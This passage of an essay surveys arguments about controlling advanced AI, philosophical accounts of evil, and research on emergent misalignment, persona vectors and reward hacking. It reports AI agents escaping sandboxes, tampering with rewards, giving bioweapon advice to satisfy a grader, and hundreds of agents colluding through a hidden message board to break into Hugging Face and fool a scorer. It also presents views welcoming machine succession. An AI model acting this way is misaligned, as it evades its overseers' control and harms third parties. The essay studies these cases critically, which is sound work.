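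These are large concessions, because ordinary engineering can keep AI safe only if companies do it. The incident is also a problem for Pinker's view, since he expected ordinary constraints to keep large institutions like OpenAI from being reckless. Kapoor and Narayanan now want laws that make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how the companies govern themselves. They still think the incidents support their view that warnings will come before catastrophes, because the agents drew wide attention while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

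Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, defend the tool view differently. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice when an instruction had become absurd, so an all-powerful machine that mindlessly follows orders is a contradiction. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions have begun and can't question it. On this view, the break-in showed the limits of AI's generality and wasn't a rebellion. That may be correct, but an agent that commits a burglary because it is continuing a story has still committed a burglary, and a system that can't question its plans seems poorly suited to long unsupervised work.

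Further incidents at careless companies would be weak evidence about whether control is possible. Stronger evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view would be agents repeatedly escaping from companies that had taken all the known precautions, or one doing great damage before anybody noticed. They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, an agent might be able to talk its supervisors into removing its restrictions. Bengio's version can be tested sooner. It would be seriously weakened if LawZero's small models turned out to be no more honest than ordinary ones, or honest but much less capable.

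## The view that no one should control all minds

Bengio fears that somebody could use a perfectly honest AI system to build a dictatorship. Richard Sutton is more afraid of the urge to control AI. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award for pioneering reinforcement learning. He thinks societies do best when nobody decides what everyone else should want, and he expects that to remain true when some members are machines. The economist Robin Hanson holds a similar view for different reasons. Both compare strict control of AI to slavery, as Deutsch does, but neither relies on his theory of creativity.

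### Controlling machines and controlling people

In a keynote speech in Edmonton in May 2025, Sutton listed what he saw as calls for centralised control of AI, including open letters asking for a pause, demands to align AI to people's goals, and limits on computing power. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he compared these with calls to control what people say, and with tariffs and economic sanctions. He found the arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people "eerily similar" and thought that fear drove both. He wanted "decentralized cooperation" instead, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. For example, a baker and a customer cooperate although one wants money and the other wants bread. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) repeats the comparison between the politics of AI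 and the politics of people.

Sutton had already made a related case in 2023, at a public discussion that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* He argued that it is arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He suggested treating some AI systems more like citizens than tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars. Their goals wouldn't have to match ours perfectly, since people with different goals manage to live together.

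The comparison is a good argument against a single authority that would fix every AI's goals, because no competitor could expose that authority's mistakes. But not every policy on Sutton's list needs a central authority. A worldwide pause would, but alignment wouldn't, because a thousand companies could each give their machines different aims. A hospital's AI could then trade with a brewery's AI much as Sutton hopes, even though their owners had chosen their goals.

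Leaving AI unregulated wouldn't guarantee decentralisation either. If one company's models got far enough ahead, free competition could end in a monopoly. A government that broke up the company would be using central power to keep control dispersed. Trade between a baker and a customer also relies on courts and police. Fear led people to create many of these institutions, as well as fire regulations, which are mostly a good idea.

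Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, points out that Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, Sutton's counterparts at Canada's two other AI institutes, both worry about catastrophe. Sutton doesn't share that worry, but according to BetaKit he admitted that humans often "suck" at cooperation.

### Why Sutton expects machines to succeed us

Sutton also thinks that people will lose their dominant position whatever they do. Later in 2025 he gave Patel a four-step argument for this in *Richard Sutton*. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, so there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond the human level to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that "succession"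 to digital minds, or to humans who have augmented themselves with technology, is inevitable.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Even without a world government, countries have sometimes held back from a technology. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being. Holding back from AI would be much harder, because it promises far more money and military power than cloning does. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, calls it a myth that we can do nothing. He complains that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will determine the pace, and both say they are in a race with China. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply to the last step that an AI has only the power that people give it. The most intelligent people rarely rule, though differences in intelligence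 among humans are tiny compared with the one Sutton has in mind between humans and AI.

Sutton's first step is also hard to reconcile with his speech in Edmonton. If nobody can impose a single point of view on the world, centralised control of AI is not much of a danger. He could answer that failed attempts at control still do damage, as the American prohibition of alcohol did.

Sutton grants that succession could go well or badly, but he encourages people to think positively about it. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a great success in that effort. He also asks us to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Animals and plants are replicators, and parents can make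 an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Designers who understood it could improve it deliberately. Sutton says we can choose whether to regard designed beings as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and he dislikes the sense of entitlement in the thought that we were here first.

Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, so kinship with whoever takes over is not enough to reassure us. Patel added that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution both brought change, and that even a Russian who was tired of the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being proposed. Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its career. Sutton asked whether there are any universal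 values. Patel thought not, but said we can still give children a good education. Sutton largely agreed, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

That condition is hard to combine with the rest of his view. If most people don't want machines to succeed them, a succession they can't prevent is not voluntary. His pride in the age of design also depends on developers understanding what they build, and they mostly don't. There's no reason to expect them to understand the systems Sutton favours any better, since those systems would keep learning from their own experience.

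### Descendants who are unlike us

Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks that people who fear AI are mostly afraid of the future. He argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that human cultures are very flexible. They have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, and he expects that rate to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even without AI. They will be "unaligned" and more powerful than us, and some of us may live to meet them. Lantz writes in *Tales from the Drift Wars* that someone asked Hanson whether human values had really changed that much. Hanson answered that they had, on gender, family, work, religion and much else.

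Hanson argues that if our human descendants would be as strange as our artificial ones, people who fear only the artificial ones are showing partiality. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says that evolution taught us to fear strange and powerful rivals, but that AIs are our descendants. He argues that for at least ten thousand years we have inherited most of what shapes our behaviour through culture rather than DNA, and that we are now passing on our laughter, friendship, law and liberty to AIs. He compares fear of AIs to wanting to forbid people to leave Earth because space is bigger and its inhabitants might one day come back and kill everyone. He thinks it makes no sense to be hostile to one kind of descendant before any of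 them exist.

A ban on leaving Earth would be foolish largely because the settlers would be people, so we know roughly what they would be like. Hanson's opponents dispute whether AIs would resemble us that closely.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett takes a view similar to Hanson's. He expects even unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share many of our moral concepts, so he thinks favouring human values over theirs is arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He would be as happy to give them some control over the future as he is to give it to human children.

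Hanson also uses the comparison with descendants to attack the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like MIRI's essay, the book argues that training may not give a mind the goals its makers intended. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that the same argument would apply to our human descendants, since evolution and culture train them too. He suspects that we can predict something about a mind from its training. He also doubts that all our influence must come early, since people might be able to keep rewarding good behaviour for a long time.

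The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson's critique in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* He agrees that people have often mistaken the merely different for the dangerous, but argues that it is right to fear someone who likes murder and gains a lot of power. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours. He finds Hanson's point about human descendants more interesting and more uncomfortable. If human values would drift until the future contained nothing we could recognise as good, even after careful thought, someone who cared about the future would have a reason to influence human values too, and no reason to relax about AI.

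Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that we are, but that almost anyone would be glad of the process that produced their values, even creatures who loved suffering. He would rather ask whether the Greeks, after thinking it over, would be glad they hadn't. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, preserving it forever would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values.

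One of Hanson's readers mentioned a simpler difference between the two futures, that all humans die in one of them. New generations of humans have always replaced their parents, mostly without killing them. Hanson asks how sure we can be that this would continue if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. That is a fair question, but even descendants with repugnant values would need food and breathable air, which AIs running in a data centre would not.

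### Competition as a form of control

Hanson also has an economic reason for calm. In *AI risk, again*, published on Overcoming Bias in March 2023, he argued that we already live with superintelligences of a kind, since a large organisation can do far more than any single person. Its leaders exploit their position at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, and economists call these gains "rents". Competition between organisations keeps rents tolerable. AIs might be harder to control because they would be faster and culturally more distant from us, but Hanson thinks people would still have a rich and growing future even if rents rose two- or fourfold. If leaders now take 5% of what an organisation produces, a fourfold increase would leave 80% for everyone else. An AI venture might occasionally suffer something like a coup, but each venture would be a small part of the world.

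A sudden takeover would require one small project to outgrow the rest of the world. It would also have to keep its key innovation from its rivals, manage its enormous growth, and hide its changed goals from the people testing it. Hanson accepts that this is logically possible, but thinks it is very far from anything in our experience. He worries more that fear will stop progress, as he thinks it did with nuclear power, and that slowing AI down would require a dangerous degree of central control.

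The comparison with organisations is useful, but a company run entirely by AIs would have no human employees who might object or leak. The history of corporate rents provides no evidence that losing those employees would make the problem only four times as large.

Hanson wrote in 2023 that it was too early to learn much about controlling future AI, just as nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control twentieth-century weapons. He preferred to work harder on control once concrete, serious problems appeared. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. That problem is concrete enough that, by his own reasoning, people should now work harder on control.

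### Who would hold the controls

One argument for spreading control applies even if every powerful AI obeys perfectly and feels nothing. If one person commanded them all, opponents couldn't build a rival force, because the machines wouldn't help them. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator lost the army's support or died. An army of obedient machines would not desert, and it could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes.

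The ruler might also be malevolent. In their 2020 essay "Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors", David Althaus and Tobias Baumann cite dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao to argue that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits do exceptional harm when they gain great power. They add that advanced technology could make this harm far worse and longer-lasting, and they recommend research into hard-to-cheat tests for these traits.

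Malevolent people are rare, but that is not very comforting if they are more likely than others to gain power. Suppose one person in a hundred is malevolent, and malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top. The chance that the winner is malevolent is then (0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1), or about 9%. That is a high risk for a position that nobody can take back, and a winner who starts out decent might not remain so.

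Someone who finds hostile machines far-fetched can still take this danger seriously. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less worried about AI killing humanity than about some humans using it to oppress, hurt and kill others.

This is a strong argument against a single owner, but it doesn't show that machines should be free. Many obedient machines with many owners would also prevent rule by one person. A free machine that defeated its rivals would itself be a single ruler. Spreading control also carries a risk. If eight billion people each had a powerful AI that would do anything they asked, and one in ten million wanted to kill as many others as possible, 800 people would have the means to try. Our survival would depend on whether defence is easier than attack, which may differ between computer viruses and biological ones.

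### Shaping without dominating

Carlsmith (2024) shares much of Sutton's unease about control. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he worries that people who trust neither nature nor intelligence to produce anything good will end up wanting to control the whole universe, like the paperclip maximiser they fear, though they would fill it with something else. He argues that the same mistrust easily extends to other humans, since few of us would want a neighbour to have unlimited power to remake the world. He sees much of the AI problem as a more intense version of the old problem of balancing power among people with different values. Liberal societies have learned something about that, including tolerance and respect for boundaries.

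But Carlsmith doesn't think tolerance is enough for a good future. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among wild bears until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith therefore defends shaping what we create, and responds to the writer C. S. Lewis. In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis argued that if people who reject objective morality try to shape the values of later generations, they can only be tyrants. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

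Carlsmith cautions that present-day training doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch. Developers start with a system that already has some tendencies and change them step by step. If a model had become someone with views of its own, and its developer retrained it because it objected to its work, that would be much closer to brainwashing Sally than to creating Bill. So the boulder example justifies choosing a new mind's character, but not correcting that mind forever.

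Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that we could go on correcting a superintelligence even if we were entitled to. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that we should build powerful tools instead. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he imagined being the one supervised. Waiting for approval would hamstring him, so he would probably make many of the decisions himself. Real control means being able to understand what a system is doing, change its goals, and switch it off, and he thinks each becomes harder as the gap between us and the system in speed, size and complexity grows.

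Aguirre and Sutton agree that people probably couldn't control a superintelligence for long. Sutton concludes that we should welcome it, while Aguirre concludes that we shouldn't build it. Aguirre has to show that people could agree not to build it, which Sutton denies in the first step of his argument. Sutton's optimism depends on the superintelligence continuing to cooperate with people once it no longer has to.

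### Cooperation across a gap in power

At the 2023 discussion, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to accept, because the first settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a couple of centuries. But people don't trade with birds, so unequal groups of humans provide better evidence.

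A frail pensioner can safely own a house next door to a boxer because the police and the courts are much stronger than the boxer. If AIs held most of the hard power, they would also be the police, and Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans would still bind them. Hanson hopes that older minds could retire and live off their investments, though he concedes that this is far from assured. AIs might respect human property because they needed secure property among themselves, but a powerful group can keep the law among its members and break it with outsiders. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, yet in 1838 soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokee from their homes, while the settlers' property rights remained secure.

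Luxembourg is a more encouraging case. It is rich and safe among much larger neighbours, though Germany invaded it twice in the twentieth century. Trade and law can hold between unequal parties for long periods, especially when the stronger party would lose more than it gained by conquest.

Suppose two groups can either divide 100 units of wealth peacefully or fight for all of it. If they are evenly matched and a war would cost each of them 20 units, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer an equal split. Now suppose one side is 99% certain to win and the war would cost it only 1 unit. Fighting is worth 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98 to that side, so it will keep the peace only if it gets at least 98 units. Cooperation can therefore survive a huge gap in power, but the weaker side gets very little. That might still be plenty, since 2% of an economy a hundred times the size of today's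 would be twice today's entire economy. But the weaker side must trust the stronger to keep the bargain next year, when a war may cost the stronger side even less.

The calculation assumes that neither side has any scruples about conquest. Scruples hardly matter when the two sides are evenly matched, because both would lose more than they gained from war, but they matter more than anything else when one side could take everything with almost no losses. So the larger the gap in power Sutton expects, the stronger the case for caring what values AIs start with.

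It also treats the AIs as a single side, an assumption that one of Carlsmith's readers objected to. Smart people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being smart. AIs with different interests might likewise divide along other lines, and an AI that tried to recruit others for a takeover would risk exposure each time it approached one. Carlsmith told Patel that when power is more distributed, an AI has to weigh what it would gain from a takeover against its chance of success and the alternatives. Sutton adds that even copies of one mind might not trust one another. A copy that had gone to study Indonesia might return with hidden goals, and the original could lose its own mind by absorbing what the copy had learned.

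These points count against the idea that all AIs would automatically act as one. But the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that large numbers of agents can sometimes join in the same attack. Rivalry among the strong also does not always protect the weak. In the nineteenth century, the European powers competed fiercely, yet together they took over most of Africa.

Competition among AIs could also go badly even if none of them plans to harm us. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system becomes vastly more intelligent than the rest, with "AI polytheism", in which many compete. Millidge asks how human values might survive in the second case. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Vincent Conitzer describes "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". These resemble the tragedy of the commons, where each person's reasonable choices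 add up to a result that nobody wanted. For example, two pricing programs might each respond sensibly to the other and together raise the price of insulin.

Human societies limit such problems partly through shared norms. Hadfield argues in *Alignment is social* that cooperation depends on shared judgments about what is acceptable, that no fixed document can fully spell these out, and that AI systems should be able to understand these norms and adapt as they change. The baker and the customer rely on hundreds of such norms without noticing. An AI could take part in decentralised cooperation in a similar way, but someone would first have to make it care about the norms, which means shaping its goals.

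## Whether a machine can be good or evil

If someone taught an AI to care about our norms, we might call it a good machine. But we also call a knife good without praising it morally, and perhaps a machine could be good or evil only in that sense. Whether it could be good or evil in the way a person can depends on what being morally good or evil requires.

### What evil requires

In the broad sense, anything bad is an evil, including a toothache, a hurricane or a white lie. An AGI that killed people would be an evil in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) distinguishes this from a narrow sense, in which "evil" is the strongest moral condemnation and applies only to moral agents and their actions. People who ask whether an AGI could be evil usually mean the narrow sense.

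Philosophers disagree about what makes an act evil and not just wrong. Claudia Card defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs", and counts a harm as intolerable if it makes life not worth living from the victim's point of view. On her account, the culprit's motive can be almost anything that doesn't justify the harm. Others think an evil act requires malice or a particular feeling. Hillel Steiner holds that evil acts are wrong acts that the person doing them enjoys. Critics reply that a serial killer's murders would be evil even if he felt nothing, and that a white lie isn't evil just because the person telling it enjoys it.

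Eve Garrard thinks evil lies in what fails to move a person. If you see a child drowning in a shallow pond, the danger to the child should keep you from even considering whether your clothes will stay clean. An evildoer is so concerned with the clothes that the child's danger doesn't move them at all. Critics find the theory too strict because it wouldn't count a man as evil if he felt a slight urge to help but still chose to stay dry.

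The laboratory assistant that switched off the containment checks to save a few hours didn't want anyone to die. If evil requires malice or pleasure, it did nothing evil, however many people the virus killed. On Garrard's theory, though, this is an almost perfect case of evil, because the assistant gave the deaths no weight against the hours saved. A human driver who routinely ran down pedestrians because their lives didn't matter to him would also seem to be an evil person, even if he felt nothing. Arendt reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, and found no monstrous motives in him, only a failure to think about what he was doing. So a superintelligence that wiped us out without malice, because we were in its way, could be evil on several of these theories, provided it was a moral agent.

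Nobody disputes that something must be answerable for what it does in order to do evil. A rattlesnake can kill people but can't do evil, because it isn't answerable. Philosophers do dispute whether some humans are answerable, and the difficult human cases have counterparts among machines.

Psychopaths don't care about right and wrong. Motivational internalists believe that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no pull against it, so they conclude that a psychopath doesn't know that murder is wrong, only that other people forbid it. Externalists think that knowing right from wrong takes only intelligence, which psychopaths have. A paperclip maximiser that had mastered every book on ethics would be in the same position as a psychopath. An internalist would have to say that it had never understood the books, but an externalist could call it evil.

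Susan Wolf imagines Jojo, the son of a dictator who tortures people for pleasure. Jojo spends his childhood at his father's side and grows up with the same values. Wolf argues that he isn't responsible for torturing people himself, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. A machine with bad values didn't choose its training either, but her argument excuses it only if it can't tell that what it does is wrong. When asked, nearly all of today's language models correctly answer that torture is wrong.

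Ignorance is also an excuse, unless the agent is to blame for being ignorant. The assistant that trusted a faulty pressure sensor did nothing evil. If it had avoided checking the sensor because it preferred not to find a fault, it would not have had that excuse.

Some philosophers would rather stop using the word "evil". Philip Cole argues that people call a killer evil when they can't explain why he killed, and that the word doesn't supply the explanation. Others warn that calling someone evil implies he can never change, which makes prison or execution seem the only answer. Both objections are stronger for machines, because engineers need to know why a system did harm, and they can often change it far more easily than a court can change a murderer.

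### Whether evil needs a mind

Moral evil, such as war or torture, comes from human agency, while natural evil includes earthquakes and famines. In *Artificial Evil*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that this division is incomplete because autonomous software produces a third, hybrid kind.

They also separate being a moral agent from being responsible. On their view, a moral agent needs no free will, feelings or other mental states. It must interact with its surroundings, act without waiting for instructions and adapt, and its actions must be able to do good or harm. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly the set of features an observer uses to describe it. A program that decided which patients received kidneys, and revised its own rules as the results came in, would qualify. If it let patients die for no good reason, it would do evil.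 It would make no sense to resent the program, but its owners could correct it or switch it off.

This lets us judge what a system does without first solving the problem of consciousness. But *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises the conditions, and they seem too broad. A strain of influenza infects people, spreads without instructions and adapts to our immunity, and its effects are bad. If that is enough to make it a moral agent, artificial evil is hard to distinguish from natural evil.

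Véliz (2021) defends the opposite view in *Moral zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms are a sort of moral zombie, because they can behave like moral agents without experiencing anything. She thinks an agent must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. An algorithm that feels nothing can at most have a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each. Véliz concludes that such a system can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons or be accountable for what it does.

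Moral understanding may not require the ability to feel pain. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still know that it is wrong to burn someone. But they do feel grief and fear, so Véliz could make the weaker claim that a moral agent must be able to feel something. It is less clear whether a machine that felt nothing would lack moral understanding or could gain it in a different way from humans. Pinker doubts that anyone can determine whether a machine has feelings. If he is right, and being evil requires feelings, we may never know whether a particular AGI is evil.

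If Véliz is right, an AGI without feelings could be neither good nor evil. An AGI with feelings might be either, so her argument doesn't rule out an evil machine. If Floridi and Sanders are right, an individual system can do evil whether or not it has feelings, but only through its effects, so their view gives no reason to condemn AGI as a whole.

### Evil as imbalance

Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, treats evil as something that can happen to any system. Building on work by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, he describes every mind as balancing individuation, the drive to maintain its own boundaries and identity, with self-transcendence, the drive to go beyond what it has been. Evil results when either drive leaves its healthy range. Too much individuation makes a mind's boundaries so rigid that they confine it, while too little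 causes the mind to dissolve. Too little self-transcendence leads to stagnation, and too much leads to grandiosity. The usual cause is a struggle with other systems over limited resources.

On this account, no AGI would be evil by nature, but any AGI could fall into evil, as could the company that made it or the country that hosted it. Goertzel reports that he has fallen into evil himself more than once. He therefore rejects the idea that the world will be safe once the good guys control AGI.

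The advice is sensible, but the definition handles ordinary cases poorly. A professional torturer with a settled identity, a happy family and an interest in self-improvement seems both well balanced and evil. A recluse who never changes his habits is stagnating but harms nobody. Goertzel might answer that the torturer can't really be in balance, but then he would need a way to measure balance without first deciding who is evil.

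### Malicious answers from bad code

Whichever theory of evil is right, researchers can test whether a machine behaves as if it wanted to hurt people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that behaved well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

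In the controls that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Training on insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the change. It apparently mattered whether the code looked like a betrayal of the person who had asked for it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct and incorrect answers, in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then trained copies of the model on either the correct or the incorrect answers and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm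 or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. An answer that merely expressed a desire for more power didn't count.

Training on every set of incorrect advice produced misaligned models, while training on correct advice did not. A model trained to give bad advice about cars told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so training on bad advice can't simply have undone the effects of safety training.

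One explanation was that the models had copied the malice of whatever wrote the bad examples. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning. It received no examples of bad answers, only a score that rewarded inaccuracy, and it still became broadly misaligned. In the reasoning written before their answers, some of the retrained versions referred to themselves as a different character, such as a "bad boy". The original o3-mini more often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

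The change was easy to reverse. When a model had been trained on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained above its original level.

Many of these answers can rightly be called malicious, since the model had nothing to gain from them. But they read more like a stage villain's lines than the plans of someone who wants people dead. A real enemy would have reason to hide its hostility, and would probably not give it up after training on 120 examples of secure code. This is some reassurance about the model's aims, but a model that is only playing a villain could do as much damage with access to a bank account as one that meant harm.

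### A direction labelled "evil"

As a language model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a "direction", a pattern of change in these numbers that accompanies some trait in the output. Wang and colleagues used a program that breaks the activations into 2.1 million such directions. They picked the 1,000 that had strengthened most after the bad training, then tested which of them changed the model's behaviour.

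The researchers named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in a normal GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. It also gave early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model was still passing the misalignment test perfectly. Several of the other leading features were related to sarcasm and satire.

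In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models that anyone can download. By strengthening single features, they got well-behaved models to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and they brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

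In 2025, researchers at Anthropic calculated what they called persona vectors. They described a trait in words, prompted a model to display it and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Suppose a network had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 1 when it played an evil character and 2 and 3 when it didn't. The "evil" vector would be +3 and −2. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so.

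The label comes from the researchers' description. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts such vectors, defines the evil persona as seeking "to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans out of malice and hatred". It similarly defines a humorous persona, a passionate one and a "loser" who lacks confidence and gives up easily.

In these experiments, strengthening or weakening a feature changed the model's answers, so the feature helps cause them. A model can therefore contain a fairly compact representation of villainy, and bad training can unintentionally strengthen it. This helps explain the odd jump from insecure code to bank robbery. A villain would write insecure code, so strengthening the representation helps the model produce the code it is being trained to write, but it also brings out other villainous behaviour.

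But finding an "evil" direction in a network doesn't show that the network is evil. Any model that can write dialogue for Iago or recognise a threatening letter needs some representation of malice. Nobody would infer from the "loser" vector that the model was in despair. Finding an "evil" direction also doesn't show that anything in the network wants people to suffer, or that the hostility would persist between conversations. And it is no evidence that the network feels anything, which Véliz would require before calling it a moral agent.

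Some philosophers think a person can be evil just by being disposed to evil, without ever acting on it. If a model turns vicious when researchers adjust its activations, that doesn't show it already had such a disposition, just as we wouldn't conclude that a kind woman had been cruel all along if a surgeon could make her cruel by stimulating her brain. Developers should worry more that models can become misaligned without such adjustments. In the experiments at OpenAI, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice in the training data was wrong, and a careless company could easily train a model on data that bad.

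### When models learn to cheat

Companies often accidentally reward their models for cheating. If a company rewards a coding assistant whenever its code passes a set of tests, the assistant may learn to tamper with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Its researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that learning to cheat could also lead to deception and sabotage, and that strict instructions not to cheat made both more likely. A forum post, *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, emphasises another finding, that describing the cheating differently in the prompt could stop the bad behaviour from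 spreading.

According to the post, a model infers from its training what role it is supposed to play. Succeeding by breaking a strict rule is evidence that the role is a rule-breaker, but cheating as part of an agreed exercise is not. This would also explain why training on insecure code did no harm when Betley's examples presented the code as educational.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects. A model they trained to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers on their main test, though it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

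*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model about as large as Anthropic's Opus models, on 80 environments that they knew to be vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' computers to steal an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. In one simulation it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and decided against it for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus concluded that the target seemed real and carried out the attack anyway. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

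Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or nothing to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or gain rewards beyond the current task. This is an unusually clear case of indifference. Hacker-Opus did harm when it stood to gain, unlike the model trained on insecure code, which was nasty even with nothing to gain. The finding also gives some support to Byrnes's fear that rewarding success makes systems ruthless, although the training had rewarded cheating as well as success.

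Hacker-Opus also shows that a good record may prove little. Its makers say it is very hard to detect any problem with it through normal behavioural tests. After real security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned of such severe misalignment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Failures outside the laboratory are harder to interpret because there is no control group. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes between harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which it acts on motives of its own. The first is misuse, at least if the user means harm. The second can look a lot like spite. In one case, an AI agent published a hit piece about a software maintainer. To call that malice, we would need to know whether the agent would have attacked him even with nothing to gain, or was only trying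 to pressure him.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the break-in at Hugging Face in much more detail. Two researchers from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and records of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Many had impossible tasks because the test's designers had accidentally included programs that nobody could break into by the required method. Agents looking for ways to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

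About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers.

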